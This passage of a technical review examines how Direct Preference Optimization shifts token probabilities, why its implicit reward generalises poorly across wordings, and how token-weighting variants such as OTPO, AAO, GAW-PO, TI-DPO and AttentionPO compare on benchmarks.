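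Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. A small update on one pair changes those log-probabilities in proportion to

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \propto \lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w\cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \propto g_w\cdot g_l - \lVert g_l\rVert^2$$

The change in the chosen answer's log-probability minus the change in the rejected answer's is $\lVert g_w - g_l\rVert^2$, which is never negative, so the margin does not shrink. But the chosen answer loses probability whenever $g_w\cdot g_l$ exceeds $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$. This requires the rejected answer to have the longer gradient and the two gradients to point in similar directions. Suppose the chosen answer's gradient has length 1 and the rejected answer's has length 2. If their cosine similarity is 0.3, the chosen answer gains 0.4 units. If it is 0.8, the chosen answer loses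 0.6 and the rejected answer loses 2.4, so the margin still grows by 1.8.

*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) also finds that gradient similarity determines the direction of the change. In its experiment, the chosen answer's log-probability rose slowly at first and then fell. One likely reason is that the rejected answer's gradient grows as its tokens become less likely, until it is larger than the chosen answer's gradient. Training the model on the chosen answers before DPO probably makes this happen sooner.

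Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can occur even when DPO trains on a single prompt with one-token answers. Each prompt stated an opinion and asked the model whether it agreed. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose sharply. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of it went to the same word with different spacing or capitals. These figures are the largest drops during training, averaged over ten prompts.

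Their explanation rests on how a model stores words. Each token has a vector, and its logit is the product of that vector with the hidden vector representing the text so far. Training moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's. Whatever the two tokens have in common drops out. In this invented example, the first coordinate stands for a negative answer and the second for something else that separates "No" from "Never":

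| Token | Vector | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | (1, 1) | 0.85 | +2 | 0.53 |
| Never | (1, −1) | 0.05 | −2 | 0.0006 |
| Yes | (−1, 2) | 0.10 | +4 | 0.46 |

The hidden vector moves along (0, 2), which carries no information about negation, and "Yes" benefits most because it has the largest second coordinate. Training also changes the token vectors, which helps "No", so whether displacement occurs in practice depends on which effect is stronger. By analogy, a pair contrasting "Warsaw" with "Kraków" might teach the model little about Poland and shift some probability to "Paris". Razin and colleagues tested words of agreement and disagreement, so it is unknown how often this happens with names.

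For longer answers, they derived a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

$$\text{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

$H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden vectors over each answer's tokens. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. If the two sums have equal norms, the score is at most zero, and it equals zero when the sums are identical. A pair of answers that differs in one fact scores close to zero.

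Razin and colleagues sorted UltraFeedback pairs by CHES and ran DPO separately on groups of 512. Groups with higher scores always had larger falls in the probability of the chosen answers, and in groups with low scores that probability rose. Edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to change to turn one answer into the other, did not predict displacement. So displacement is worse when the two answers are close in the model's internal representation, and counting the words that differ is a poor guide to that closeness. Almost all hidden vectors in the data had positive inner products with one another, so pairs with a longer rejected answer also tended to score high. This agrees with the earlier argument that a longer rejected answer leads training to lower token probabilities in general.

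The harm was clearest in safety training. Razin and colleagues had models write two answers to each unsafe prompt and marked refusals as better. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% after DPO. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop. It also raised refusal rates more than adding a loss term that directly rewards the chosen answer.

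Where the lost probability goes matters for facts. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found a shift towards answers outside the training data, and *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) found that probability concentrates on outputs in which the model is already confident. If the model's most probable answer is a common misconception that appears in neither the preferred nor the rejected response, it could gain probability. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that DPO tends to worsen maths and reasoning, where few answers are correct. Probability lost from one opinion may move to another reasonable opinion, but questions about a date or a birthplace also have few correct answers, so probability lost from a correct answer will usually move to a wrong one.

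Displacement doesn't always lower the probability of factual tokens, however. A long answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so it can fall even when the log-probability of "Warsaw" rises. Razin and colleagues also note that DPO usually improves general performance, which suggests that much displacement is benign. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes the theory as still partial.

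### Learning the wording instead of the fact

Even when training raises the probability of a factual token, the model may learn only one way of stating the fact. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* explains this by analysing a single training update. An explicit reward model scores an answer from its internal representation of the finished text, so raising the score of one answer also raises the scores of others with similar representations. DPO's implicit reward depends on the probabilities of the specific tokens in the answer, so raising the reward for one wording of a fact can lower the probability of other wordings.

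Take one-word answers to "Where was Marie Curie born?", with "Warsaw" chosen and "Paris" rejected. If only the final weight matrix changes, an update raises the logit of "Warsaw", lowers that of "Paris" equally, and leaves all other logits alone:

| Answer | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warsaw | 0.50 | +1 | 0.76 |
| Poland | 0.30 | 0 | 0.17 |
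| Paris | 0.10 | −1 | 0.02 |
| France | 0.05 | 0 | 0.03 |

The remaining 0.05 belongs to other answers. "Poland" is true, but its implicit reward is now negative and equal to that of "France", because both probabilities shrank by the same factor. Learning to prefer "Warsaw" to "Paris" therefore taught the model nothing about "Poland" and "France". The study proves more generally, under the same restriction, that the implicit reward ranks pairs of one-token answers that never appeared in training no better than chance. An explicit reward model can rank them correctly if its representations are well organised.

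In a controlled test, the researchers wrote four answers expressing agreement and four expressing disagreement, and trained both kinds of reward model to prefer agreement. Both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases made of different tokens, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so training had pushed the implicit models' rankings of the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

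Less artificial tests gave a mixed picture. The table shows average ranking accuracy for six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UltraFeedback | new UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | the same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
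| RewardMATH | new RewardMATH pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | maths from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The second maths row is the best evidence for the paper's argument, because the implicit reward's accuracy fell to chance on a different set of maths answers while the explicit reward kept its accuracy. The chat results support the argument less well. Rewording lowered the explicit models' scores by 8.7 points and the implicit models' by 4.4, so the explicit models stayed ahead mainly because they had started ahead. After training on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward was also better than the explicit one at judging maths and code, which the study does not explain.

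In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one step of training on a single pair made the chosen answer more likely, along with versions of it that differed by synonyms, punctuation or small rephrasings. This seems to contradict the paraphrase test, but these versions probably shared most of their tokens with the chosen answer, while the paraphrases in that test shared few. Together, the results suggest that DPO generalises across wordings to the extent that they share tokens. Training on "She was born in Warsaw" may make "Curie was born in Warsaw" more likely but not "her birthplace was the Polish capital".

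A model can even recognise correct answers that it cannot write. The implicit reward study trained the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to tell whether a route through a network visits every point once and returns to the start. The model ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly but generated no valid routes. This is possible because the reward depends on the relative change in an answer's probability. At β = 0.1, a correct answer can lead by 0.1 after its probability has grown by a factor of at most 2.7. If that probability started at one in a billion, the model will still practically never produce the answer.

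### Hedging after preference training

In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) counted how often a model used hedges such as "appears to be" before and after DPO, which none of the experiments above did. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answers questions about images, on VLFeedback, a set of answers rated by GPT-4V, and compared its output on three tests before and after training.

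| Test | "Appear(s) to (be)" | All hedges | Answers with a hedge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMBER | 649 → 1,252 | 1,413 → 3,075 | 79% → 98% |
| Object HalBench | 143 → 376 | 441 → 1,046 | 77% → 100% |
| MMHal-Bench | 6 → 53 | 20 → 142 | 11% → 55% |

The hedge counts are not adjusted for length, so longer answers could account for some of the rise. The preference labels account for much of it. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. The model's own hedging then rose by a factor of 2.3. The DPO objective continues to favour more hedging even after the model hedges as often as the chosen answers do, because each further increase widens the margin on pairs where the chosen answer hedges more.

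Hedging is useful if it separates doubtful claims from reliable ones. A model that is often wrong about blurry objects should write "there appears to be a bottle" when it is unsure. Suppose 20 of 100 claims are false and the model hedges 30. If 15 of the hedged claims are false, a hedged claim is wrong half the time and an unhedged one about 7% of the time. If only 6 are false, both kinds are wrong 20% of the time, and the hedge doesn't help the reader tell them apart. Liang and colleagues don't report how often hedged and unhedged claims are false. Because 98% of answers contain a hedge, readers can't learn much from its presence about which answers to doubt, though hedges could still mark the right claims within those answers.

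Their test of the judges raises further concern. They used rules to add hedges to 96 answers, whether or not the claims were true, along with an introductory phrase and a sentence of filler. Three AI judges scored the altered answers 0.17 to 0.20 points higher on average, so they rewarded the uninformative hedges or the padding.

The model also became somewhat more accurate. On AMBER, the proportion of mentioned objects that weren't in the image fell from 7.7% to 5.8%. This measure counts objects whether or not the sentence hedges, so the extra hedges don't explain the improvement. Since hedging and accuracy rose together, a count of "appears to" can't show that factual tokens were under-optimised.

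### Wrong labels as a rival explanation

The extra hedging isn't good evidence of misplaced token credit either. The label favoured answers with hedges, so DPO was fitting the label correctly when it rewarded "appears". Credit is misplaced when the label is right about the facts but the reward goes to other words. A flawed label and misplaced credit can produce the same confident falsehood, but they need different fixes.

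Liang and colleagues changed the labels and kept standard DPO. In each pair, they preferred the answer that had more of its internal features also activated by the image. With these labels, preferred and rejected answers contained almost equal numbers of hedges. After training on them, LLaVA-1.5-7B named at least one absent object in 17.2% of its AMBER answers, compared with 32.7% under GPT-4V's labels. It also mentioned fewer of the objects present, with coverage down from 54.3% to 48.0%, but it kept its advantage when they compared models at equal coverage. Every token had the same weight throughout, so better labels alone made a large difference.

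Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, make the case for text. Their example is a rater who prefers a confident statement that Sydney is the capital of Australia to a plain "Canberra". Their method, F-DPO, uses GPT-4o-mini to mark each whole answer as factual ($h=0$) or hallucinated ($h=1$). If the chosen answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, it swaps them. It then demands a larger margin wherever the two marks differ:

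$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta(m - \lambda\,\Delta h)\big)\big], \qquad \Delta h = h_l - h_w$$

Here $m$ is the margin before multiplication by β, and λ is 100. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

| Model | Before training | DPO | DPO, swapped labels | Margin only | F-DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
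| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 17.6 | 15.0 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 26.0 | 23.4 | 15.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 6.8 |

Ordinary DPO made four of these five models less factual, but swapping the labels helped all five. F-DPO also beat DPO on two smaller models, although one of them, Gemma 2 2B, still hallucinated more than before training. Wrong labels are therefore part of the problem, and F-DPO reduces hallucination without weighting any token.

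But the margin had a larger effect than the swap on four of the five models, and it does so without correcting any labels. It changes the factor that scales every update in a pair from $\sigma(-\beta m)$ to $\sigma(\beta\lambda - \beta m)$. With β at 0.1, a pair whose scaled margin $\beta m$ has reached 3 normally has a factor of 0.047. Under F-DPO the factor is 0.999, about 21 times as large. If grammar and style had widened $m$ before the model learned the facts, this larger factor would keep the factual tokens training. Much of F-DPO's success is therefore compatible with the theory it seems to rival.

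The margin-only run is also harder to interpret than it looks because it kept the pairs with a hallucinated chosen answer, for which $\Delta h$ is −1. If the formula applied to these pairs unchanged, their starting factor at β = 0.1 would be about 0.00005, and the wrong labels would have had almost no effect on training.

The same AI model supplied the labels and the scores, which may inflate F-DPO's results. Its labelling instructions also counted vague or incomplete answers as hallucinated, and in two published examples it scored an answer 1.0 out of 10 for factuality because the answer helped with something illegal or unethical. On AlpacaEval prompts the differences were small, and Qwen3 8B hallucinated slightly more after F-DPO than after DPO. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, don't depend on the judge, but here the test measured how well models rank given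 answers rather than how well they write their own. Qwen2.5 14B picked the single correct option 50.0% of the time before training, 47.2% after DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO.

Even with accurate preference labels, DPO may not credit the tokens that state facts. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) built its pairs by checking the claims in ten answers to each prompt and preferring the answer with the higher share of supported claims. More accurate answers tended to be shorter because they left out false statements, so DPO trained the model to write much less. To limit this effect, the paper kept DPO's equal token weights but used only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than 10%. Mask-DPO instead changes how credit is assigned within an answer, by masking content according to fact checks.

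## Reweighting tokens with the model's own signals

Fact checks need a reliable source and somebody, or some model, to consult it. Several methods avoid this cost by looking for important tokens in signals that the model already produces, such as its hidden vectors, gradients and attention. These methods all change the same part of DPO. Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, write the margin with a weight ω in front of each token's implicit reward:

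$$m_\omega = \sum_t \omega_{w,t}\,\hat r_{w,t} \;-\; \sum_t \omega_{l,t}\,\hat r_{l,t}$$

Every weight is 1 in standard DPO, 0 or 1 in ConfPO, and learned in Se-DPO. If training treats the weights as constants, the gradient of the loss for one pair is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-m_\omega)\Big[\sum_t \omega_{w,t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t}) - \sum_t \omega_{l,t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})\Big]$$

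A weight therefore scales the token's own update and changes how fast the token widens the margin. A wider margin weakens the updates to every token in the pair. Suppose an answer has one factual token and one function word, their gradients have equal lengths, and neither affects the other. The table shows how far each log-probability has risen by the time their weighted sum reaches 1.

| Weight of fact, function word | Rise for the fact | Rise for the function word |
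| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2, 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1.33, 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Doubling only the fact's weight makes the pair reach the same margin sooner, and by then the model has learned the fact less than it would have with the original weight. The model learns the fact more only if the function word's weight falls at the same time. A fair test of a weighting method therefore has to separate the effect of the choice of tokens from the effect of the total weight.

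Weights can also stop shared text from cancelling. The shared opening of the Curie pair cancels in the margin only if each word has the same weight in both answers. Otherwise, its function words affect the margin.

### OTPO: more weight on matching tokens

OTPO, the method of Li, Huzhang and colleagues, gives more weight to tokens that have a close counterpart in the other answer. Their reasoning resembles majority voting. If a model answers the same question twice, the parts the answers share probably address the question, and the parts that differ are more likely to be extras.

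To find counterparts, OTPO uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material from one set of places to another at the lowest cost. Each token in the chosen answer starts with about one unit of material and ships it to tokens in the rejected answer. The cost $M_{ij}$ of shipping from token $i$ to token $j$ is the distance between their vectors in the model's last layer. The plan $\Gamma$, which lists how much goes from each token to each other token, minimises

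$$\sum_{i,j}\Gamma_{ij}M_{ij} + \epsilon_1\sum_{i,j}\Gamma_{ij}\log\Gamma_{ij} + \epsilon_2\big[\mathrm{KL}(\Gamma\mathbf 1,\mathbf 1)+\mathrm{KL}(\Gamma^{\top}\mathbf 1,\mathbf 1)\big]$$

The $\epsilon_1$ term spreads the shipments out. The $\epsilon_2$ term pulls the total shipped to or from each token towards 1, but allows a smaller total if every token in the other answer is far away. This total is the token's weight. OTPO then rescales the weights so that each answer's weights add up to the length of the shorter answer. The calculation adds little time to a DPO run.

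In a worked example, OTPO gives every token in "The capital of France is Paris" a weight above 1.5, including the function words "the", "of" and "is". The phrase "the birthplace of Victor Hugo", which appears only in the rejected answer, gets less than 0.7. Hugo was born in Besançon, so OTPO weakens the penalty on a false statement.

The main experiment used Llama 3 8B Instruct and its own answers to UltraFeedback prompts, with ArmoRM as the ranker. OTPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from DPO's 48.1 to 53.4, which the paper describes as a 10.9% increase because it divides the gain by DPO's score. The raw win rate fell from 51.5 to 47.6, and the answers became 17% shorter. Two of the paper's control runs separate the choice of tokens from the total weight:

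| | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 48.1 | 51.5 |
| OTPO's weights, DPO's totals | 48.5 | 52.1 |
| Uniform weights, equal totals | 52.6 | 46.4 |
| OTPO | 53.4 | 47.6 |

Giving the two answers equal total weight added 4.5 to 4.9 points to the length-controlled score, while choosing tokens by optimal transport added 0.4 to 0.8. Most of OTPO's advantage in this setting therefore comes from correcting for length, which needs no information about individual tokens. In the other three combinations of model and dataset, OTPO's length-controlled gain over DPO was 0.5 to 1.7 points.

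In the main setting, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 75.0% with DPO to 70.5% with OTPO. SamPO, which compares equal numbers of randomly sampled tokens from the two answers, scored 70.4%. This suggests that equalising the totals caused the drop, although SimPO also does this and scored 75.1%. In the other settings, OTPO's GSM8K score was within 0.2 points of DPO's.

Li, Huzhang and colleagues also replaced each token with padding and recorded how much ArmoRM's score fell. These drops had a correlation of 0.76 with OTPO's weights. This is a rare attempt to compare token weights with each token's effect on the score, but the paper illustrates it with only one answer, the one about Paris, in which ArmoRM also gives more weight to the direct statement than to the details that follow.

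### AAO: less weight on matching tokens

Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization*, start from the same comparison between answers but do the opposite. They call a token ambiguous if the other answer contains the same token or a similar one. They argue that training is less effective because DPO pushes such a token's probability up in the preferred answer and down in the rejected one.

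The argument is incomplete because whatever doesn't cancel reflects a difference between the two contexts, which may matter. For instance, the answers "Warsaw, not Paris" and "Paris, not Warsaw" contain the same words but make opposite claims.

AAO compares tokens by their input embeddings, the vectors that represent them before the model has read any context. Each token gets a score $S$ between 0 and 1 for its closest counterpart in the other answer. (The printed formula would give every token a score of 1, but the text describes scaling similarities over all pairs of tokens across the two answers.) Two thresholds, $a$ and $b$, then determine the weight:

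$$\omega = \begin{cases}(1-S)^2 & \text{if } S > a\\ 1 & \text{if } b \le S \le a\\ 1+S & \text{if } S < b\end{cases}$$

A small added layer sets the thresholds during training. It needs 62.5 megabytes and made one training run 0.4% longer. The last line of the rule is odd because a token with no counterpart gets a weight of 1, while a token just below the threshold gets a weight above 1.

A token that also appears anywhere in the other answer has $S=1$ and gets a weight of 0. Almost any two long answers both contain "the", "of" and "and", so AAO should remove most common function words from the loss. It also removes every fact that appears in both answers. These effects are inferred from the formula, since Li, Yin and colleagues don't report which words lost weight.

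On UltraFeedback, AAO raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score of Llama 3.1 8B Base from DPO's 22.5 to 28.4, and its Arena-Hard score from 26.0 to 41.0. For the Instruct version, the gains were 2.2 and 13.1 points. Random weights did worse than DPO on both length-controlled scores, so reweighting alone was not enough. But AAO also adds two terms to the loss. One directly raises the log-probability of the chosen answer, which works against likelihood displacement even when all tokens have equal weights. Removing either term reduced AAO's scores, so the token weights don't account for all of its gain.

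### Both rules on the same pair

The shortened Curie pair, "Warsaw in 1867" and "Paris in 1867", shows how much the two rules differ. For OTPO, suppose the distance is 0.5 between the two copies of a shared word, 1.5 between the cities and 3 between all other pairs, with $\epsilon_1=1$ and $\epsilon_2=0.2$. For AAO, suppose the cities have a similarity score of 0.5 and the thresholds are 0.6 and 0.3. The distances and the similarity score are invented.

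| Token | DPO | OTPO | AAO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warsaw / Paris | 1 | 0.65 | 1 |
| in | 1 | 1.17 | 0 |
| 1867 | 1 | 1.17 | 0 |

AAO keeps only the city, the word that decided the verdict. OTPO gives the preposition "in" nearly twice the city's weight. The extra weight has a limited effect because the two updates to "in" largely cancel, but the city's direct update is still a third smaller.

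AAO works here only if the cities' similarity score is low enough. At 0.7, their weight would drop to 0.09 and the model would learn very little from the pair. AAO fails completely on "Curie left Warsaw for Paris" and "Curie left Paris for Warsaw", because every word has an identical counterpart and so gets a weight of 0. OTPO compares context-dependent vectors and keeps the total weight fixed, so the misplaced cities would still get an update.

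Published results can't show which rule is better, because neither paper tested the other's method and they used different Llama models and judges. Both methods beat DPO in their own experiments, but OTPO's gain came mainly from giving the two answers equal total weight, and AAO's came partly from extra loss terms. A more informative experiment would keep OTPO's total weights and reverse its ranking of tokens within each answer. If matched tokens carry the useful signal, the reversed version should do worse.

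### GAW-PO: comparing gradients

Both rules use similarity between tokens to estimate what an update will do. GAW-PO, by Dutulescu and colleagues, bases this estimate on gradients. If a rejected token's gradient points in the same direction as the chosen answer's, making that token less likely also tends to make the chosen answer less likely. GAW-PO reduces the penalty on such tokens and leaves every chosen token at a weight of 1.

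For each rejected token, let $g_t^-$ be the gradient of its log-probability. GAW-PO compares it with two directions, one from the chosen answer in the same pair and one averaged over all chosen answers in the dataset:

$$s_t = \max\big(\langle g_t^-, g^+_{\text{pair}}\rangle,\ \langle g_t^-, g^+_{\text{global}}\rangle\big), \qquad \omega_t = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\right)$$

Taking the larger inner product protects a token that agrees with either direction. Dividing by the largest absolute score in the answer keeps the input to σ between −1 and 1, so the weights stay between 0.27 and 0.73, and even the token that conflicts most with the chosen answer keeps less than three quarters of its DPO penalty.

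This formula doesn't reduce the weight of function words as a class. A confidently predicted word has a small gradient, so its inner product with any direction is usually close to zero and its weight is close to 0.5. Uncertain tokens have larger gradients, so their weights can be further above or below 0.5. A confidently predicted "of" will therefore often have a higher weight than a correct name and a lower weight than a wrong one.

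Three published examples partly support this picture for content words. In a chemistry answer, "acid" had a low weight where it was correct and a high weight where it was wrong. In a list of drug combinations, correctly copied drug names had low weights, while the token that introduced an invented combination had a high one. The later pieces of the invented name had low weights, since they followed naturally from the first. The examples were hand-picked, and Dutulescu and colleagues don't give average weights for function words or facts.

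Calculating a full gradient for each token of a 7-billion-parameter model would take too much compute, so GAW-PO attaches a small adapter with about 160 million parameters and measures gradients only there. It avoids storing these gradients by using forward-mode differentiation, which computes in a single pass the inner products between one direction and the gradients of all the tokens in an answer. Computing the weights still took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run, but later runs on the same data can reuse the weights.

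### The 0.97-point gain

Dutulescu and colleagues started with a version of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model that had been trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. From the preference data its developers had used, they kept about 209,000 English, single-exchange pairs, and trained for one pass with β at 0.1. They then averaged scores over 11 benchmarks in maths, reasoning, code and question answering, with three runs each. These benchmarks have checkable answers, so the scores don't depend on a judge's opinion.

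GAW-PO averaged 41.99 across the 11 benchmarks, compared with 41.02 for DPO, and scored highest of all the tested methods on 8 of them. Almost three quarters of the net gain over DPO came from a 4.4-point improvement on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, and a 3.4-point improvement on LiveCodeBench. On GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, GAW-PO scored 29.8, below both DPO's 33.3 and the starting model's 31.5.

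The average is hard to interpret because GAW-PO trained at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, five times DPO's rate of $2\times10^{-6}$. When both methods used the higher rate in another experiment, their scores were similar at the larger values of β. Much of the 0.97-point gain may therefore come from the learning rate.

### What happens as β falls

The other experiment by Dutulescu and colleagues, which lowered β in steps from 0.2 to 0.002, gives much stronger evidence for GAW-PO. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model before the pair's updates weaken. To reach a margin of 3, the log-ratios of the two answers must differ by 30 when β is 0.1 and by 1,500 when it is 0.002. DPO can produce much of this difference by making the rejected answer's tokens extremely unlikely, including the correct ones.

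DPO did best at a β of about 0.02 and deteriorated quickly below that, losing nearly all its ability on the benchmarks at 0.002. GAW-PO kept improving as β fell and reached 47.8 at 0.002, higher than DPO at any β in the sweep.

Two controls at β = 0.002 show how much of this depends on choosing the right tokens. One gave every rejected token a weight of 0.489, the average of GAW-PO's weights, and the other drew weights at random between 0 and 1.

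| Benchmark | GAW-PO | Uniform weights | Random weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of 11 | 47.8 | 45.7 | 44.5 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 75.4 | 62.4 | 53.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 67.8 | 65.0 | 64.0 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 70.0 | 68.0 | 67.9 |
| GPQA (science) | 35.0 | 34.8 | 34.8 |

Uniform weights prevented the collapse, so most of the stability comes from roughly halving the penalty on rejected answers. This may help partly because text shared by both answers no longer cancels completely. The opening of the Curie pair cancels in DPO, but weighting the rejected copy by 0.489 leaves about half of the upward push on the chosen copy. The same is true of correct facts that appear in both answers. Training then resembles DPO with some ordinary training on the chosen answer added, which AAO's extra loss term also provides.

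Choosing tokens by their gradients added another 2.1 points, but more than half of that came from HumanEval+, where the score varied widely with the number of directions. When Dutulescu and colleagues replaced the single dataset-wide direction with two, the score fell to 63.0, about the same as with uniform weights. With four directions it was back at 75.6. The two-point gain on MMLU is the best sign that gradient-based weights help with factual questions, but GPQA showed no clear benefit.

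### TI-DPO: sensitivity to each token's embedding

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization*, use gradients differently. Their method, TI-DPO, takes the model's highest logit when it predicts the last token of an answer. It then measures how much that logit would change if the input embedding of each earlier token changed slightly:

$$I_i = \Big\lVert \frac{\partial \max(z_{\text{last}})}{\partial e_i} \Big\rVert_1$$

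Here $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $z_{\text{last}}$ contains the logits for the last prediction. TI-DPO scales these values so that they add up to 1 and mixes them with a bell curve centred on the middle of the answer, because language models tend to make too little use of the middle of a text. It also adds a loss that pulls newly generated answers towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one.

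The signal is weakly connected to the rater's verdict. It measures how much a token affects the model's prediction of how the answer ends, which it can do strongly without being the reason anyone preferred the answer.

Even so, TI-DPO has the clearest published example of low weights on function words. In an answer advising someone with a headache to see a doctor, "that" had a weight of 0.02 and "and" had 0.03, while "attention" had 0.85 and "self-medicating" had 0.89. This is one chosen example, and none of its heavily weighted words is a name, date or number. In another answer to the same question, the modal verb "should", also a function word, had a weight of 0.82.

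Across three models and six benchmarks, TI-DPO averaged 62.3, compared with 57.7 for DPO. On TruthfulQA, the averages were 62.0 and 56.7. Yang, Lin and colleagues also tested uniform and random weights on Llama 3.2 3B, and both did worse than TI-DPO in every category. On reliability, TI-DPO scored 86.8, uniform weights 80.0 and random weights 78.0. Of the methods discussed here, TI-DPO therefore has the most direct evidence that choosing tokens improves truthfulness. The paper also proves that TI-DPO reaches a higher expected reward than DPO, but the proof assumes rather than shows that unimportant tokens have weights near zero.

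### AttentionPO: what the model attends to as a judge

*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AttentionPO, which shows the reference model both answers without the preference label and has it reply with the letter of the better one. Attention is how a model draws on earlier tokens when it produces a new one. AttentionPO weights each token in the answers by the attention from the letter to that token, averaged over two rounds with the answers in opposite orders. This takes two extra forward passes per pair.

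Models often attend heavily to the first token of a text, whatever it is, so AttentionPO resets that token's weight to the average. It then scales the weights so they sum to the answer's length, as in DPO.

Huang and colleagues list the tokens with the highest average weights. This is the closest thing to a count by word class that any of the methods offers. The list includes "Yes", "No", "True" and "False". For Llama 3 8B Instruct, it also includes "doesn", "wouldn" and "don", the first parts of negated auxiliary verbs, which are function words. No names or dates are in the top ten.

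The list probably exaggerates the importance of these words because it gives each token's share of its answer's weight, and shares are larger in short answers. In a two-token answer, the average share is 50%. The fragment "Ye" had an average share of 82% in the rejected answers for the other model, which is hard to explain unless it occurred mostly in very short answers. Dividing each share by the average share in its answer would correct for answer length.

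### TIS-DPO: two contrasting models

TIS-DPO, which Liu, Bai and colleagues introduced, compares the probabilities that two models assign to the same token, one that favours good answers and one that favours bad ones. If the first model assigns a token a much higher probability than the second does, that token gets a higher weight in a chosen answer and a lower weight in a rejected one.

Developers can create the contrast by prompting or training. Dutulescu and colleagues trained one model with DPO and another with the preference labels reversed, which adds two training runs. They kept the log of the probability ratio between −0.5 and 1.5 to prevent extreme weights. Because both models learn from the original labels, a phrase that is merely typical of chosen answers can get a high weight too. The published comparisons with the other methods report TIS-DPO's benchmark scores but not its weights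 by type of word.

### Comparisons with the same model and data

Two of the papers tested several of these methods under shared conditions. The first table shows Dutulescu and colleagues' results on OLMo 3 at β = 0.1.

| Method | Learning rate | Average of 11 | MMLU | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 41.0 | 66.9 | 33.3 |
| TIS-DPO | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 41.3 | 67.7 | 34.1 |
| AAO | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 40.5 | 67.1 | 30.9 |
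| TI-DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 40.9 | 67.6 | 31.6 |
| GAW-PO | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 42.0 | 67.9 | 29.8 |

TIS-DPO was slightly better than DPO at the same learning rate, and AAO was slightly worse. The AAO run used fixed thresholds instead of learned ones, and the TI-DPO run left out that method's extra loss, so neither fully tests the original method. GPQA scores varied by more than two points between runs for some methods, so the small differences there mean little.

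Huang and colleagues compared a different set of methods on two versions of Llama 3 8B, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled.

| Method | Base: AlpacaEval | Base: Arena-Hard | Instruct: AlpacaEval | Instruct: Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 9.2 | 9.9 | 33.6 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 22.9 | 38.5 | 49.0 | 54.0 |
| TI-DPO | 9.9 | 10.1 | 35.4 | 38.7 |
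| OTPO | 24.2 | 46.3 | 51.3 | 52.6 |
| AttentionPO | 21.6 | 49.7 | 60.8 | 52.1 |

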